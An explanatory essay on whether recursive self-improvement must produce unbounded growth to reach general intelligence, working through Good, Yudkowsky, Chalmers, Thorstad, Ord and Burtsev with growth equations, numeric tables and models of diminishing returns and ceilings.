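# Does recursive self-improvement need unbounded growth to reach general intelligence?

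## What do recursive self-improvement, general intelligence and unbounded growth mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help to make still better ones. People may do most, a little or none of the work in this loop. General intelligence is the ability to do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that has it. Since the 1960s, writers on AI have linked the two ideas, usually adding that once machines can improve machines, their abilities will grow without limit (unbounded growth). Whether AGI requires such growth depends partly on what these terms mean, and AI researchers use each of them in more than one sense.

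### Recursive self-improvement

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

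The argument starts from a machine that is already better than humans at everything, so it can't show that machines reach the human level through self-improvement. It also doesn't specify how large each improvement is. Each one could make the machine twice as good, or only slightly better, with the gains shrinking each time.

The name came later. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of "recursive self-enhancement" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), as one of several reasons why AIs might pass the human level quickly. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. For example, programmers might ask an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI itself runs on the old method, it can switch to the new one, which improves all its later work, including its next redesign.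 Yudkowsky contrasted this with a civilisation that invents farming and can then feed more inventors, but doesn't change their brains.

That definition did not require endless growth. An optimizing compiler (a program that turns code into a faster version) can optimize its own code, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and then never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress. In a companion essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared the compiler to someone on $100,000 a year who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 coupon every year. Their income rises once, to $100,500, and stays there. The bondholder gets compound growth only by repeatedly reinvesting the coupons. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that growth factors can feed one another in a loop without any acceleration.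 Yudkowsky agreed, and said that a loop could stall for a billion years if its output was flat or bounded.

As a forecast, though, Yudkowsky thought the middle ground very narrow: the loop "should either flatline or blow up."

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a way that comes close to requiring endless growth. Yampolskiy distinguished three grades of self-changing software. Self-modification alters code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Self-improvement tunes a system within a fixed approach and soon runs into diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less than the last. RSI requires that the system improve its own ability to improve, and a "truly RSI system", in theory, escapes diminishing returns,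 with improvements that become more substantial over time. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) relabel the second and third grades as weak and strong RSI, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" far more loosely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He includes loops in which people still do almost all the work, and loops in which an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. He also counts loops that merely multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains quickly taper off.

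Under Yampolskiy's definition, the question of whether RSI needs growth that never slows is nearly trivial, because a loop with shrinking gains isn't true RSI. That settles only what counts as RSI, since such a loop might still produce AGI. Even that isn't quite settled, because Yampolskiy allowed that some upper bound might limit any RSI software to a finite number of worthwhile rewrites, which is hard to reconcile with the "open ended" improvement in the same paper. The question is a real one under Ord's definition, which includes both loops that stall and loops that run away, so one can ask which of them would reach general intelligence.

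AI companies don't agree on what RSI means either. Some use the term for any case where AI helps improve models, and others only for AI that improves models entirely on its own, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. In the first sense, RSI has been going on for years, with programmers using one generation of models to write code for the next.

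### What counts as better

Every improvement loop needs a way to tell a better version from a worse one. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call whatever scores a candidate the evaluator. It may be a human rater, another model acting as a judge, or a verifier, which checks outputs reliably, as a proof checker or test suite does. Their survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, mainly distinguishes systems by whether the evaluator stays fixed. In bounded self-refinement, the evaluator is fixed and sits outside the system, as when a model keeps rewriting a program until the program passes a given set of tests. In open-ended RSI, the system also changes its own criteria of improvement, so there is no fixed standard to measure it against. Nearly all the work they found is bounded.

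"Bounded" in this sense describes the evaluator, not how far growth can go. Progress on a test suite must stop at the top score. A proof checker is also fixed, but there is always another theorem to prove. A fixed evaluator with a top score could in principle test for everything people can do, and a system that reached that score would have general intelligence but could not improve its score further.

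Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, make a related distinction with a formula. They write one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

where $X$ is the thing that changes (a model's weights, say), $\Phi$ is the feedback, and $I$ is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. In ordinary improvement $I$ stays the same from round to round. In RSI the improver changes as well. The two can come apart: an AI agent may get steadily better at its tasks while its ability to produce further improvements stays where it was.

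### General intelligence

General intelligence has no agreed definition. Each proposed definition implies a different measure and a different threshold on it at which a system counts as generally intelligent.

The most mathematical candidate is from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in 2007 to score an agent by how well it does across all computable environments. For an agent $\pi$ the score is

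$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ runs over the environments, $V$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in each (capped at 1), and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the score. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The formula also doesn't define a threshold for general intelligence, so someone has to choose one, such as the score of a typical person. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1, which rules out unbounded growth on this scale.

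*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI more practically, as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas taken from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and the storing of long-term memories. Each area is worth up to 10 points and the threshold is 100, so a system that scores zero in one area can't qualify even with full marks in the other nine. The paper gives GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27 and GPT-5 (2025) a little under 60, with almost no points for storing new memories.

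Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also uses a much lower bar called "minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. This threshold is well below the abilities of the best physicist or composer, and very far below Good's ultraintelligent machine. A self-improvement loop could take AI past minimal AGI and then stop without producing the machine that Good's argument starts from.

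François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle tests, objects to counting skills at all. As Ord summarises the view, intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of capabilities efficiently, so it should be measured as capability per unit of input, where inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. This suggests a threshold of human efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks. A system that equals people on every existing test may still fall short of that threshold if it needed thousands of times more examples to get there. An improvement loop that only added data and chips could greatly raise a system's score on Hendrycks's scale without raising its score on Chollet's.

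### The systems doing the improving

Most of the AI that now takes part in AI research, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, has an autoregressive language model at its core. Such a model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The procedure is short:

1. A program splits the text so far into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. A neural network processes the whole sequence and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as a candidate for what comes next.
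3. A sampling rule picks one token, usually one of the more probable.
4. That token joins the text, and the procedure starts again from the longer text, until the model produces a token that means "stop".

"Autoregressive" refers to step 4, in which the model's output becomes part of its input. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the tokens before it. The network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) usually don't change while it generates text.

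The weights come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program shows the network an enormous amount of existing text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. A model with only this training is good at continuing text plausibly, and some arguments about the limits of language models are really about this kind of model.

Current systems are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. One widely used method, group relative policy optimization, which Liu and colleagues trace to a system called DeepSeekMath, compares answers within a group. If four of sixteen attempts at a maths problem are right, training raises the probability of those four and lowers that of the other twelve. Unlike pretraining, which favours what people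 wrote, reinforcement learning can give the top score to an approach nobody has written down, as long as the evaluator judges the answer correct.

Models also write reasoning text before they answer. Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can store intermediate results, detect a mistake and try another approach, and use more computation on harder problems. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that extra computation on search and revision at this stage can help more than using a larger model.

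A model can also use tools through the software around it, called a harness or scaffolding. The harness detects requests in the model's text, runs a search or a piece of code, and adds the result to the text for the model to read. It can also keep notes between sessions. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a model is an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers once. So a limit on the next-token predictor alone may or may not limit the system that does the research.

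### Four claims about growth

Growth is bounded if there is some finite level it never passes. The level it approaches is its ceiling. Growth is unbounded if it eventually passes every finite level, however slowly. No two of the claims "growth is bounded", "growth is slowing", "growth won't be explosive" and "AI won't reach general intelligence" are equivalent, though people often treat the first as the same as the others.

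Growth can keep slowing without ever reaching a ceiling, so a slowdown alone can't show that a ceiling exists. Suppose one loop makes successive gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, while a second makes gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After four rounds their totals are 2.08 and 1.88, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. The second loop's total never exceeds 2, but the first, which Ord uses as an example, eventually passes every level. It needs 12,367 rounds to pass 10, which would take more than 230 years at a round a week. Unbounded growth can therefore be too slow to be useful in practice.

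"Explosive" usually means super-exponential growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising so that it eventually overtakes every exponential. The extreme case is singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date if the model held until then. Steady exponential growth is neither super-exponential nor singular, but it still eventually passes every finite level. Growth can also be fast without being explosive. In Ord's example, a loop makes AI research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, so each year brings as much progress as people would have made in a decade.

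Whether AI reaches general intelligence depends on where the threshold lies on the chosen measure and whether progress gets that far. This can't be determined from the shape of a growth curve alone. J. S. Hall pointed out that general intelligence is possible without unlimited growth. If people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to a human, that AI should be able to build another at the same level, but this doesn't imply that either could improve itself without limit.

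People probably conflate the claims because they assume a self-improvement loop must either stall or explode. Ruling out an explosion then leaves only a stall, which seems to end progress toward AGI. But human researchers can keep improving an AI that has stopped improving itself. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, they have to do this at the start, because a young AI left to improve itself "would almost immediately flatline."

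## Can improvement that levels off still reach general intelligence?

Improvement that levels off can still reach general intelligence if it levels off high enough. On most definitions, general intelligence is a fixed level on some measure, and a self-improvement loop can reach that level whenever its ceiling is higher. This holds whether the ceiling is slightly above the level, far above it or absent. Whether a real loop has a high enough ceiling is an empirical question. The best-known arguments about an intelligence explosion mostly don't help answer it, because they are about what happens after machines have passed the human level.

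### Three loops that slow down

Suppose a system scores 60 on a test of general ability, the threshold for general intelligence is 100, and the first round of self-improvement adds 24 points. Each later round adds a fixed fraction $q$ of what the round before it added. The ceiling is then

$$60 + 24 + 24q + 24q^2 + \dots = 60 + \frac{24}{1-q}$$

and the outcome depends on $q$:

| Each gain as a fraction of the last | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Ceiling |
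|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84 | 96 | 102 | 105 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 93.6 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 84 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

When each gain is half the last, the third generation crosses the threshold of 100, even though all later gains will total only 6 points. When each gain is 0.4 of the last, the scores approach 100 but never reach it. That gap wouldn't matter in practice, because no definition of general intelligence is precise enough to distinguish 99.99 from 100. At 0.3, the scores level off almost 6 points short.

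All three loops have diminishing returns and a ceiling, so neither property distinguishes the one that succeeds from the two that fail. Early scores may not distinguish them either. Raising $q$ from 0.4 to 0.41 would let the fifth generation cross the threshold, but it would raise the score after two generations only from 93.6 to 93.84.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) uses halving gains to argue against runaway growth, saying that such a system would never more than double its intelligence. The limit is double only if the first gain is half the starting level. In the example above, the first gain is 40%, so the limit is 1.8 times the starting level. Either way, the example doesn't show that the limit is below human intelligence, and Walsh predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years in the same paper.

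Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* that diminishing returns needn't produce a ceiling, citing the same series (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) that Ord uses. This is correct, but it does little for the prospects of AGI, because a loop with those gains would need about 130 quadrillion generations to climb the 40 points from 60 to 100. At one generation per second, that would take over 4 billion years. The halving loop, which does have a ceiling, needs only three generations.

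That comparison is a bit unfair because the halving loop started with a much bigger gain. If the unbounded loop also began with 24 points, followed by 12 and then 8, it would reach 104 in the third generation too. Reaching a nearby threshold therefore depends on how large the first few gains are compared with the gap, whereas whether growth is bounded depends on the infinite tail of the series.

The number of generations also doesn't determine how long they take. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats unbounded gains and shrinking generation times as separate conditions, and a loop needs both to reach infinity by a finite date. If each generation took half as long as the last, even 130 quadrillion of them would together take less than twice as long as the first. But if the first took a year, a generation would last less than 30 picoseconds after sixty halvings, and Ord thinks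 it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

### Chalmers's argument

The most careful version of the case for an intelligence explosion is by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

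1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be AI++. By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Each premise also assumes there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

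Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments, neither of which involves machines improving machines. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, human engineers should be able to do the same faster.

The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Learning algorithms and ordinary programs are probably extendible. Biological reproduction isn't, and brain emulation might not be, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent.

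Only the third premise needs a loop, in which each system designs a better one. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, so it should be able to design a better system than its creator could, AI₂. By the same reasoning, AI₂ can design AI₃, and enough steps lead to AI++ if each is at least some fixed size. This requires that a gain in intelligence always bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

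The thesis might fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers, or because returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%. If the halving continued forever, the total improvement would be about 21%, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

But human-level AI appears in the first premise, before the proportionality thesis is used. Someone who rejects the thesis loses the argument for AI++ but can still expect AGI for whatever reasons they had before. Good's older argument has the same structure, since it also starts with a machine that people have already built, without explaining how.

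Today's self-improvement loop starts below the human level. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents now automate parts of AI development, including machine-learning engineering, the low-level code that runs on AI chips, and the design of other agents. It is still unclear how well their improvement loops can raise the efficiency of frontier AI research. Chalmers allowed for such a loop, writing that the path to AI++ "need not start at the human level", but he didn't find it obvious that systems below that level could amplify intelligence. Today's loop partly avoids this difficulty because people still take part and can do what the machines can't.

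Proportionality affects whether a loop that starts below the human level produces AGI, but a much weaker version is enough, because the gains only need to cover the remaining distance. With Chalmers's shrinking series of gains (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), a system that starts at 83% of the threshold would cross it, while one that starts at 80% would stop at about 97%.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, self-improving agents would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, so the paper isn't a case against AGI, though some of its objections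 could become one.

Reaching general intelligence requires far less growth than reaching a singularity. Thorstad calculates that at 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, which is far too slow for a singularity. At the same rate, going from 60 to 100 would take about 26 years.

They also differ in how long the growth must last. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader asks why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Another replies that a short acceleration would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. Thorstad's paper also uses the population example. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026, but the UN projection that Thorstad cites flattens out at around 11 billion. A curve that levels off like this still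 passes every level below its plateau.

Thorstad's five objections don't all count equally against AGI. One is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. This objection is weaker against AGI than against a singularity, because humans show that human-level intelligence is possible, but we have no example of an intelligence as far above humans as humans are above mice. A commenter on *Summary* replies that economic growth has accelerated over the very long run, so further acceleration wouldn't be extraordinary, but concedes that this doesn't establish a singularity in intelligence.

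The objection with the most supporting data is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded over forty US-approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

One possible reply, from Chalmers's earlier paper, is that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped invent the computer, and an average person would have produced nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, and that the argument confuses intelligence with skill at design. A better reply, also in the comments on *Summary*, is that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the problems get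 harder. Progress would then speed up even though each doubling was harder than the last.

How much the objection matters for AGI depends on how far AGI is from current knowledge. Thorstad says that falling productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge." The objection hardly matters if AGI is a few ordinary advances away, but it could be decisive if AGI needs a long series of hard discoveries. The data on drugs and chips don't show which is true.

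Thorstad's third objection concerns bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This limits the speed of progress, but a slower loop can still reach general intelligence. A bottleneck in abilities would be worse for AGI, since a zero in any of Hendrycks's ten areas is enough to miss the threshold. Developers can sometimes get around a shortage of one input by using more of another, though this isn't guaranteed to work for every missing ability. For example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that systems short of good training data could train on what they generate through their own interactions.

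Physical limits are a strong objection to growth by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Physics allows human-level intelligence, since brains have it, and Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum possible intelligence. But the existence of brains doesn't show that today's chips and algorithms can reach human level, and their limits could still stop self-improvement before it gets there.

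Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but it's hard to believe computers became that much more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially.

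This counts against an explosion, but linear improvement passes any fixed threshold if it continues. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) added 5 points to the system that starts at 60. It would need eight such increases to reach 100. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with better hardware contributing a factor of 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. At that pace the system would reach 100 in eight years, or in about twelve if investment stopped rising and the other trends continued. The objection is a reason to doubt AGI only if the inputs stop growing before the system reaches the threshold. That is possible, because eight tenfold increases would multiply effective compute by 100 million.

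### General intelligence without the loop

AGI may not need self-improvement at all. Walsh thought that people might have to program much of a superhuman AI "painfully ourselves". In Ord's picture of an intelligence explosion, human-only research already makes AI exponentially better before the explosion starts. If that phase lasted long enough, it could produce AGI without self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger scale, new kinds of AI, and large groups of AI agents working together.

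*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a model in which AI could reach general intelligence even if improvement has a ceiling. The model sets current capability at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the ceiling of the current research approach at 1. Progress gets harder as capability nears the ceiling. At the halfway point, the same direct effort yields a quarter of the original progress. Even if AI gives no help and research effort stays constant, capability still reaches 0.5, in the time it would have taken to cover the whole distance to the ceiling at the original speed. Reaching superintelligence takes four times as long as reaching AGI.

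This result depends on where Burtsev put the threshold, which was an illustrative choice. If AGI were at 1.1, neither people nor machines could reach it without a scientific advance that moved the ceiling. The model does establish that fast progress and self-amplifying progress are different. In Burtsev's terms, a loop amplifies itself when the boost an improvement gives to later research outweighs the rate at which research gets harder. Capability can cross 0.5 even if the loop never meets that condition, and more chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing whether the loop meets it.

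Chip performance kept doubling through the eighteenfold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites, because companies kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad calls this unsustainable. If AI research also needs ever more effort for each advance, and the supply of human researchers and investment stops keeping up, AI labour may be the only input that can still grow quickly. Self-improvement might then be necessary in practice to reach AGI, but it wouldn't have to be unbounded, because it would only need to supply the effort that people couldn't.

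Developers now use AI agents throughout development, so nobody is likely to try to reach AGI without any help from AI. If AGI arrives, it may therefore be hard to tell whether the self-improvement loop was essential or just made it arrive sooner.

### Two bad inferences

Concluding from diminishing returns that there will be no AGI requires at least three further claims. The gains must shrink fast enough to have a finite total. The resulting ceiling must be below the threshold, unlike the ceiling of 108 in the first example. And the ceiling must not be raised from outside the loop, although human researchers might do that by inventing a new architecture or training method. The weaker conclusion that AGI won't come soon requires only that the remaining gains be small or slow. Evidence of a slowdown is relevant to all of these claims, but it doesn't establish any of them by itself.

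The opposite mistake is to conclude that AGI will follow because AI now helps to improve AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the basic objection that more AI participation in research doesn't show that each cycle of improvement keeps adding to the capacity for the next, and that improving one component may not improve the system's general research ability. Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, improved some of them and then stopped making progress.

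Even a self-improvement loop that keeps going might improve the wrong abilities. Chalmers separates the ability that amplifies itself from the abilities that people care about, and asks how closely they are connected. Programming is a natural candidate for the first, since better programmers can write better programming systems. But a machine could become extremely good at programming without getting much better at making peace or solving social problems. Such a loop would produce general intelligence only if better programming also improved these other abilities, or at least made the machine better at building systems that have them.

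## What do diminishing returns do to a self-improvement loop?

In the growth model that economists and AI forecasters mostly use, diminishing returns slow a self-improvement loop but never stop it. The loop levels off only if the model adds another assumption, such as a limited stock of discoveries, and even then it may speed up for a while first.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ be some measure of how capable an AI system is, and suppose that the speed at which $A$ rises depends only on how high it already is. The usual equation is

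$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the speed of improvement, and the constant $k$ sets the overall pace. The growth exponent $r$ measures how much a better system helps with further improvement. At $r = 0$, a better system doesn't help, and $A$ rises by the same amount every year. At $r = 1$, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. Between 0 and 1, doubling the capability raises the speed but doesn't double it. If $r$ is negative, each advance makes the next one slower.

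The time needed to reach a given level follows directly. At level $A$, a small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/kA^r$. With $k = 1$, adding up the steps from 1 to 100 gives

$$t = \int_1^{100} \frac{dA}{A^r} = \frac{100^{\,1-r} - 1}{1 - r}$$

except at $r = 1$, where the answer is the natural logarithm of 100. The same sum gives the time for a second hundredfold rise:

| $r$ | Time from 1 to 100 | Time from 100 to 10,000 | Shape of growth |
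|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 5,000 | about 50 million | square root of time |
| 0 | 99 | 9,900 | linear |
| 0.5 | 18 | 180 | quadratic |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 | infinite at time 2 |

Below $r = 1$, the second hundredfold rise takes longer than the first, and above $r = 1$ it takes less time. At 1.5 the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many such rises fit into two units of time, so growth is singular. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a general bound on the date. If the speed is always at least $kA^r$ with $r$ above 1, then $A$ becomes infinite no later than

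$$T = \frac{A_0^{\,1-r}}{k(r-1)}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. If $r$ is 1 or less and $k$ doesn't itself grow without limit, there is no such date.

### From human researchers to AI labour

The exponent $r$ combines several effects that economists have studied separately. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how researchers produce new technology. As Ord writes it in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is

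$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their basic productivity. The parameter $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

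With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation with $r = 1 - \beta$, so growth is slower than exponential because $\beta$ is positive. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real technology to population growth. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate $n$, technology eventually grows at the rate $\lambda n/\beta$. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a research workforce growing 4% a year can sustain technological growth of 2% a year.

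AI changes the equation because better AI also means more researchers. Let $C$ be the amount of computing power that runs AI researchers, and let $A$ now be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour each unit of computing power provides. Total labour is then $L = CA$, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

If computing power is constant, the growth exponent is $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. This is above 1 whenever $\lambda > \beta$, so growth can be singular even though ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work.

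In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the first doubling takes a year. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 75 years. If $\beta$ is 0.5, ten doublings take ten years. If $\beta$ is 0.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the last, so ten take about five years and infinitely many would take 6.3 years.

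Several papers use $r$ for the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ instead of the exponent, so it helps to check what $r$ means in each paper. The ratio is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research labour can sustain. When AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles labour, so growth accelerates if the ratio exceeds 1. The exponent exceeds 1 under the same condition, but the two numbers usually differ. For example, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.25.

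Ord points out that if $A$ in this model is efficiency, the result is a "labour explosion", with ever more AI researchers of the same quality, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Like Good's argument, the model starts with machines that are already at human level, in this case at research.

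Before that point, people do part of the work. If human and AI labour add together, and AI supplies a share $s$ of the total, the exponent is $1 - \beta + \lambda s$. It starts near $1 - \beta$, when people do nearly everything, and rises as AI takes over. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it passes 1 when AI supplies half the labour. Labour on real tasks doesn't add up so neatly, but this shows why an exponent estimated from decades of human research can't be applied directly to automated research.

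Computing power may not stay constant. If it grows exponentially, efficiency can too, even when $\lambda$ is less than $\beta$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, efficiency eventually grows at the same percentage rate as computing power.

### Where a ceiling comes from

$A$ reaches 100 and then 10,000 for every value of $r$ in the table, and it would do so even with much worse returns. Ord lists the case $r = -999$, in which $A$ grows roughly as the thousandth root of time. A tenfold rise would then take something like $10^{997}$ units of time, which in practice means never, but $A$ still has no upper limit.

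The model has no ceiling because $kA^r$ is positive at every finite level of $A$. $A$ keeps rising however high it gets, and it reaches each new level in finite time. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple power law. So the model can't show that real AI has no ceiling, because the choice of equation already assumes that. A low or negative $r$ also can't show that a ceiling exists.

Growth is bounded only if the speed of improvement falls to zero at some finite level. In the halving loop, that level is the ceiling of 108, because each gain is half the remaining distance to it. In the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the gains fall roughly as $e^{-A}$, where $A$ is the total so far. They shrink very fast as $A$ grows but don't reach zero at any finite total, so the sum has no ceiling.

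A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, considers the possibility that designing machines is like chess, where large increases in computing speed bring only modest gains in play. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows as $T \log T$, only slightly faster than a straight line. The post is right that there would then be no intelligence explosion, but a system that started at 2 would still reach 100 in about 29 units of time.

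The simplest way to add a ceiling is the logistic equation, which biologists use for populations that run out of room:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

While $A$ is far below the ceiling $K$, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. As $A$ approaches $K$, the bracket shrinks to zero.

Suppose general intelligence is at 100, the system starts at 1, and $k$ is 1. Without a ceiling, the system needs 4.6 units of time to get there. With a ceiling at 1,000 it needs 4.7, so a ceiling that far above the threshold hardly matters. With a ceiling at 101 it needs 9.2, and with one at 99 it never gets there. Someone watching the early stages couldn't tell the last two cases apart, because in both the system reaches 10 after 2.40 units of time.

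### A loop that accelerates and then dies down

Percentage growth on a logistic curve is highest at the start, but in a self-improvement loop it may peak later, because AI becomes more useful to researchers as it improves. In Burtsev's model, research also gets harder as capability nears a ceiling, so percentage growth rises or falls depending on which effect is stronger.

Burtsev sums up the balance in a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

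$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The recursive gain $a$ is how strongly an increase in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction $\chi$ is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. The hardness $\sigma$ is how quickly further research gets more difficult. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, and its effects die away if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1.

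On the same capability scale as before, from 0 today to a ceiling of 1, the hardness at capability $x$ is $2/(1-x)$. It becomes infinite at the ceiling, so $\mathcal{R}$ must eventually fall to zero as long as the gain stays finite. At first, though, it can rise, because $\chi$ starts at one half and climbs towards 1. With AGI again at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback:

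| Recursive gain $a$ | Capability range where $\mathcal{R}$ exceeds 1 | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | none | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | none | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 0 to 0.67 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 0 to 0.87 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

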